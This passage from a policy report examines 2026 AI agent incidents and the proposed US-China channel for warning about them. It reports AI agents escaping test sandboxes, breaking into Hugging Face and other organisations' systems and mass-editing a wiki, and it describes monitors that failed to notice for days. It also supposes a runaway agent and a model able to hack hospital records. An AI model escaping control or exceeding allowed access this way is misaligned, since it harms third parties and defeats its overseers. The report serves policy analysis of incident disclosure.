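The censors evidently let the story run, which suggests that AI accidents as such are not a forbidden subject in China, even when a famous Chinese company is at fault. In January 2020, by contrast, police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors for talking about a new disease. The difference shows little, because a story about the entrances to Chengdu Zoo was not going to cause panic.

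### The American disclosures of July and August

American companies had disclosed worse incidents that summer. Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency on 9 August, summarises them fairly. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that three of its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during security tests, because someone had accidentally left internet access on. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a test.

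These disclosures can exaggerate how much more open American companies are than Chinese ones, because some of the American companies had little choice. Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted its part, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident itself quiet. According to 钛媒体, two researchers discovered in late August that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki and made more than 15,000 edits to it. Anthropic's disclosure is a better example of a company volunteering bad news, though it came just after OpenAI's admission, when every laboratory had an obvious reason to check its own tests.

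OpenAI was also slow to notice the break-in. According to 钛媒体's timeline, OpenAI's agents had working credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July, but the company's monitors didn't spot unusual activity until 19 July. Staff connected it with the break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI made its announcement the next day. A rule requiring a warning within four hours of discovery would have made no difference during the first nine days, because the company didn't yet know that anything was wrong.

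The table sets out who spoke first in each case. Meta is missing because it is unclear whether anyone spoke before the company did.

| Incident | Who ran the test or training | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Researchers linked to Alibaba | The same researchers |
| Kimi K3 | An organisation other than Moonshot | Frontier Security |
| Tencent's agents | Tencent | Swarmchasers |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
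| Anthropic's security tests | Anthropic and an outside partner | Anthropic |

#### The suggestion that escapes are advertising

Xinhua asked why American companies were making such admissions one after another and, citing Western critics, suggested that commercial hype might be part of the reason. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, said that OpenAI's warning about its model's abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Xinhua also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" when it held back its Mythos model.

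The suspicion is reasonable as far as it goes. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also saying that the model is good. But an advertisement can be true, and in this case a separate company had already reported being robbed. The UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, also recorded 19 actions by American models that clearly went beyond the limits of its tests. Seventeen of them were by one Anthropic model. (The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it found no real-world harm.)

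Tencent's behaviour is a small piece of evidence against the advertising theory. If runaway agents helped to sell models, the company might have been glad to claim these, but it was keen to deny that they were its own. However, it may have had little to gain by claiming them, since few customers would pay more for an agent because it had struggled to find out about zoo gates. Jonathan Elsworth Eicher, a leader of the Swarmchasers investigation, is quoted in National Business Daily and thinks the Tencent case is a useful reminder that such incidents really happen and are not just OpenAI's marketing.

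Xinhua's article quoted experts who took the risk seriously and ended with calls for stronger regulation. But it presented breakouts as an American problem and left out ROME, which had been in the press for five months. If Chinese officials came to share the view that laboratories exaggerate escapes to attract investors, they might discount the first report of a real escape, which would delay a warning even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

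### Why minor incidents are a poor guide to a grave one

These cases suggest that some Chinese companies and researchers will describe an embarrassing incident on their own initiative, and that at least one large company will admit to unintended behaviour once outsiders have published the evidence. Foreign governments can therefore expect to learn about some Chinese AI accidents even if the Chinese government never discloses them.

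But the people who disclosed these incidents lost very little by doing so. ROME's developers got a research contribution from disclosing theirs. Tencent spoke after the story was already public, when the chance of discovery in the decision model was 1 and silence could no longer protect the company. No foreign government had been harmed, and none had grounds to ban Chinese models or demand compensation. If a company's agent had shut down a hospital in Brazil, the company would face lawsuits and its government would face an angry ally.

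The public record also omits any incidents that were kept secret. Suppose Chinese companies had 20 minor incidents and two grave ones in 2026, and outsiders heard about a few of the minor ones while the state hid both grave ones. Foreign observers would see what they see now, as they would if the grave incidents had never happened.

After a grave incident, the company might not be free to choose whether to disclose it. It would have to report to the Chinese authorities within hours, and they could tell it to say nothing more. The National Health Commission gave laboratories a similar instruction in January 2020, so a foreigner who had predicted China's openness from its scientists' earlier publications would have been too optimistic.

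Outsiders would also find it harder to detect a serious incident in a government or military project. Swarmchasers caught Tencent's agents because the agents had left thousands of entries in records that anyone could read. An agent on a closed military network might leave no public trail until it got out. Other countries would then depend on the Chinese state to tell them, which they did not in any of the three incidents.

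## The US-China incident channel of 2026

If Beijing decided to warn another government about an AI incident, the United States would probably be among the first it considered. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, and both governments have confirmed the agreement. As of early December, neither has publicly explained how the channel will work, and it may not exist yet.

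### From Geneva to the state visit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement and no second meeting. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not require either country to warn the other about anything.

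Trump and Xi discussed the subject again at their May 2026 summit in Beijing and decided to hold a dialogue on AI. China said little about the dialogue over the summer. On 7 September, when talks were apparently approaching, it said only that the two sides were keeping in touch on AI, according to the Chinese state news site China.com.cn.

The US proposed the channel on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, without the weight of a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing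 has wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other. Li called the talks "not bad".

By coincidence, an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox the same day. The escape almost certainly would not have counted as a national security event, so Washington would have had no reason to report it on the line it was proposing.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), a piece for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that the presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House announced the deal in a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

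### What Beijing has confirmed

China confirmed the channel within a day. The White House wrote that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article, reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". A bulletin from the news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also mentions the channel.

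The two governments' wording differed slightly. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but Beijing kept calling it AI. Washington also promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November", which gave officials up to a month longer.

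China's ministries said less than the State Council. On 24 September, before the visit was over, commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism for trade consultations, the Chinese financial news service Yicai reported. He did not mention an incident line. The Geneva talks two years earlier had taken place outside that mechanism.

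Four days later a foreign journalist asked the foreign ministry about the channel, suggesting that China, which had long wanted broad international rules, was now following the narrower American approach of warnings between a few parties. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels. In the fuller version from Xinhua's Japanese service, Guo also called such contact an important path towards AI that benefits everyone. The Express Tribune used the remark in its headline, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Guo did not mention the incident channel in the published versions of his answer.

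The omission may mean little, since the State Council had already confirmed the channel and spokesmen often answer in generalities. More importantly, only the Americans have described the line as a way to send warnings. China describes it as a line for "communication" about incidents, and could use it to ask questions, deny responsibility or complain, as it complained to the United Nations about Starlink satellites. Neither government has publicly promised to report anything on it.

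### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, at a New York gala for the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the speech as the launch of the dialogue, but the talks had not started by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

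Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account does not mention the incident channel. The meeting was not a round of the dialogue that the two countries' officials were supposed to hold, though either government could call it an exchange of views on AI.

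Those officials may have met quietly later in the month, but no public account of a meeting or its outcome is known as of early December. If they didn't meet, either side could have caused the delay, and it would not show that Beijing had lost interest. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

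### How far each government wants to go

The American side has firmly opposed letting the dialogue lead to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

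Those limits allow a phone line between Washington and Beijing, but they would make it hard to expand the line into a system that Germany or Brazil could join, especially one run by an international body with its own powers. China would like other countries to take part, but through the United Nations, and Washington resists that approach. The channel is narrow partly because it is one of the few arrangements both governments can accept.

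Bessent has also claimed that Beijing now sees open-weight models as a danger to China itself. Once a Chinese company releases a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, including those that keep it from discussing forbidden political subjects, and then use the model against Chinese banks or government networks. If Beijing does hold this view, it would have a selfish reason to discuss dangerous models with Washington.

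But this account of Chinese thinking comes from an American official who was promoting the agreement, and none of the Chinese statements about the talks repeats it. The concern about open-source models in China's safety framework gives it some support, but China's leading companies still release open-weight models, which have won them users around the world. Beijing probably sees a danger in such models, but evidently doesn't think it outweighs their commercial value so far.

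### What is undecided

Five practical matters remain open. The answers in the last column are suggestions, some of which draw on existing proposals.

| Matter | What the governments have said publicly | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Washington first proposed national security events; there is no published definition | Any loss of control that may have reached the other country, with or without confirmed harm |
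| Who staffs the line | Nothing | Named contacts on both sides, on duty day and night |
| How fast to warn | Bessent wants rapid warnings; there is no deadline | A short first message within four hours, with details to follow |
| What happens next | Nothing | The recipient confirms the message, checks its own networks and reports back |
| Whether a warning can be used against its sender | Nothing | Neither government cites a warning as grounds for new sanctions |

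The definition matters most, because a government can stay silent about anything that falls outside it. "National security events" is a high bar, and each government would decide for itself whether an incident met it. Under the scheme that Gomez and colleagues proposed, a developer's loss of control would trigger escalation at once. That would cover the OpenAI escape of 20 September, but the two governments might tire of hearing about every brief escape. As a compromise, they could count an escape only if the agent may have reached computers in the other country. Chinese guidelines already sort AI incidents into four levels of severity, so Beijing could instead offer to report the top two if Washington adopted a matching scale.

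Xiao Qian has suggested appointing emergency contact points. These people would need to understand the technology well enough to pass on a server address correctly, and have the authority to return a call in the middle of the night.

Choosing the contact points could be awkward. Trade officials negotiated the channel, but few of them could stop a runaway AI agent. Emil Michael, who is designing the reporting process for American laboratories, is a defence official, and Beijing might not want to report an accident to the Pentagon. Washington would probably be just as reluctant to report one to China's Ministry of State Security. Both might more easily accept a civilian computer emergency team on each side, provided that it could reach the leadership quickly.

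A deadline would be easier to meet if the first message revealed very little. The sender could report that a system is out of control, list the addresses it may have reached and give a number to call. Leaders could authorise their contact points to send that much without asking, but still decide themselves whether to explain how the system got out. The contacts would also need practice. The title of Kelly and colleagues' paper makes a related call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. A monthly test call about a made-up incident would at least show whether anyone answers, though the defence ministries' line passed such tests and was still unreliable.

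The last matter in the table may be the hardest to settle. Courts in many countries will not accept an offer made during settlement talks as evidence that the person who made it was at fault, so that people can negotiate frankly. The two governments could adopt a similar rule and promise never to cite a warning in a sanctions notice or an export control. But American officials who had read a warning could still act on it and give some other reason, and Beijing would know this. The promise would be more believable if few people in Washington saw the warnings and none of them helped write sanctions.

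### How the channel changes the incentive to warn

A private line makes it less damaging for China's leaders to tell Washington about an accident. In the decision model's example of a severe, hard-to-trace incident, leaders narrowly preferred to warn, because the benefit of warning was 34 points and the benefit of silence was 32. If privacy halved the harm from other governments knowing, from 40 points to 20, the benefit of silence would fall to 16, and leaders would clearly prefer to warn.

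Privacy alone would not be enough to justify a warning about the contained incident, because the benefits of warning total 5.5 points and the drawbacks total the same 16. Reciprocity could make up the difference. If a Chinese warning made the United States more likely to send its own, and China valued those warnings at more than 10.5 points, China would benefit from reporting even a minor escape.

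China might well value American warnings that highly, since an American AI agent could break into a Chinese system next. But Beijing can read about many American incidents in the newspapers, so the line would mainly give it speed and technical detail. Reciprocity also works only if each side can tell when the other has failed to warn. If China sent no warnings for a year, Washington couldn't tell whether China had had no serious incidents or had hidden them.

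The harm from telling may not fall by half, either, because the message would go to Bessent, who proposed the line and runs the department that enforces America's financial sanctions. If a Chinese official reported an accident to him, he would have the power to punish the company responsible. If Beijing put the chance of a leak or a punishment at one half, the average harm from telling would be 30, and the benefit of silence would be 24. Leaders would still warn about the severe incident, but they would warn about the contained one only if they valued American warnings at more than 18.5.

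The channel also depends on the wider relationship. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on it alongside faster work on military crisis communications. They did so during a trade truce that now runs until 10 January 2027. Ng describes new friction over American limits on AI chips even as the presidents embraced in Shenzhen. If the truce collapsed, Beijing might suspend the AI talks along with the trade talks, much as it refused an American call after the balloon incident of 2023. Keeping the channel separate from the trade mechanism would make it more likely to survive a tariff dispute.

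Other countries receive no direct warning through the channel. In the runaway-agent example, Beijing would warn Washington even though none of the servers are in the United States. American officials would probably tell Germany, an ally, but they might be slower to tell Brazil, and no published rule requires them to tell anyone. Beijing might also treat the call to Washington as the end of its responsibilities. The channel is most useful when the agent is in the United States, or when Washington might mistake it for a Chinese attack.

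### A dangerous model that is already everywhere

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model in October, and people in dozens of countries download it. In December, testers in Shanghai discover that after a few days of extra training, the model can break into a program that many hospitals use to store patient records. Nobody has used it to do this yet, and the company reports the finding to Beijing.

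The channel might not apply. The discovery is a dangerous-capability event, which people would not ordinarily call an incident. Gomez and colleagues would wait until someone observed the danger in real use, and by then the first hospital might have lost its records. For a model that is already public, the finding itself would be a better trigger, because anyone who downloaded the model could make the same discovery.

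A warning could still help, even though it could not bring the model back. The American company Hugging Face and other sites could remove the files, which would slow new downloads. The maker of the hospital program could repair it, and hospitals could disconnect their most exposed machines in the meantime.

Beijing would gain less from silence here than in most cases, because foreigners can test the model as easily as the people in Shanghai can, as they did with Kimi K3. If others have a 90 per cent chance of finding the ability, silence would save the leaders an expected 4 points of the original 40, while a warning that averted a tenth of a severe harm would be worth 10. The case for warning is stronger still if Chinese hospitals use the same program. Bessent's claim matters here because leaders who thought open-weight models endangered China would count that harm as their own.

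Beijing may also have reasons to delay a warning. Foreign testers could find the ability without learning that Beijing had known about it since December, so its leaders would have little reason to fear a penalty for concealment. China's intelligence services might also want to use the weakness for a few weeks before anyone repaired it. With a model of this kind, Beijing would probably issue a warning eventually, but perhaps only when it thought others were about to find the problem.

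Even a prompt warning through the channel would reach only one of the countries that had the model. Beijing could send the details privately to the program's maker and to Washington, then publish a general warning after a fixed period. Waiting 15 days, as with the Log4j flaw, would give the maker time to prepare a fix. Hospitals in Brazil would then hear about the danger without relying on Washington to pass on the warning. But American spies could exploit the weakness during those 15 days, and Beijing might cite that risk as a reason to tell the maker before Washington.

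The United States might also use the line to warn China. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so Americans may be the first to discover that a Chinese one is dangerous. They could then tell Beijing, which has the authority to make the company withdraw the model from its own website and to stop the next release.

### Whether a warning would come too late

A line that only carries warnings does nothing to prevent the accident. An agent may have spread, and people may have downloaded a model's weights, before anyone sends a warning. The company itself may not notice for days, as happened with the break-in at Hugging Face. On this view, the two governments should spend their effort on testing models before release and agreeing which ones are too dangerous to release.

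The first part of that is already on the dialogue's agenda, which is supposed to include assessment before deployment and an exchange of testing methods. If Chinese and American testers looked for the same dangerous abilities, they would catch some of them before the weights were public. But neither government has agreed to hold back a model because the other considers it dangerous, and either seems unlikely to do so soon. A warning line would require much less of them, and it would give them some experience of trusting each other with bad news, which they would need for anything more ambitious.

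The objection holds for the first few minutes of a fast-moving incident, and for copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It is weaker for the days that follow. Germany can still switch off a server on the second day, and the agent may not yet have found another. An American president who suspected China of causing a blackout might also take several days to decide whether and how to retaliate, so a detailed message that arrived on the third day could still change the decision.
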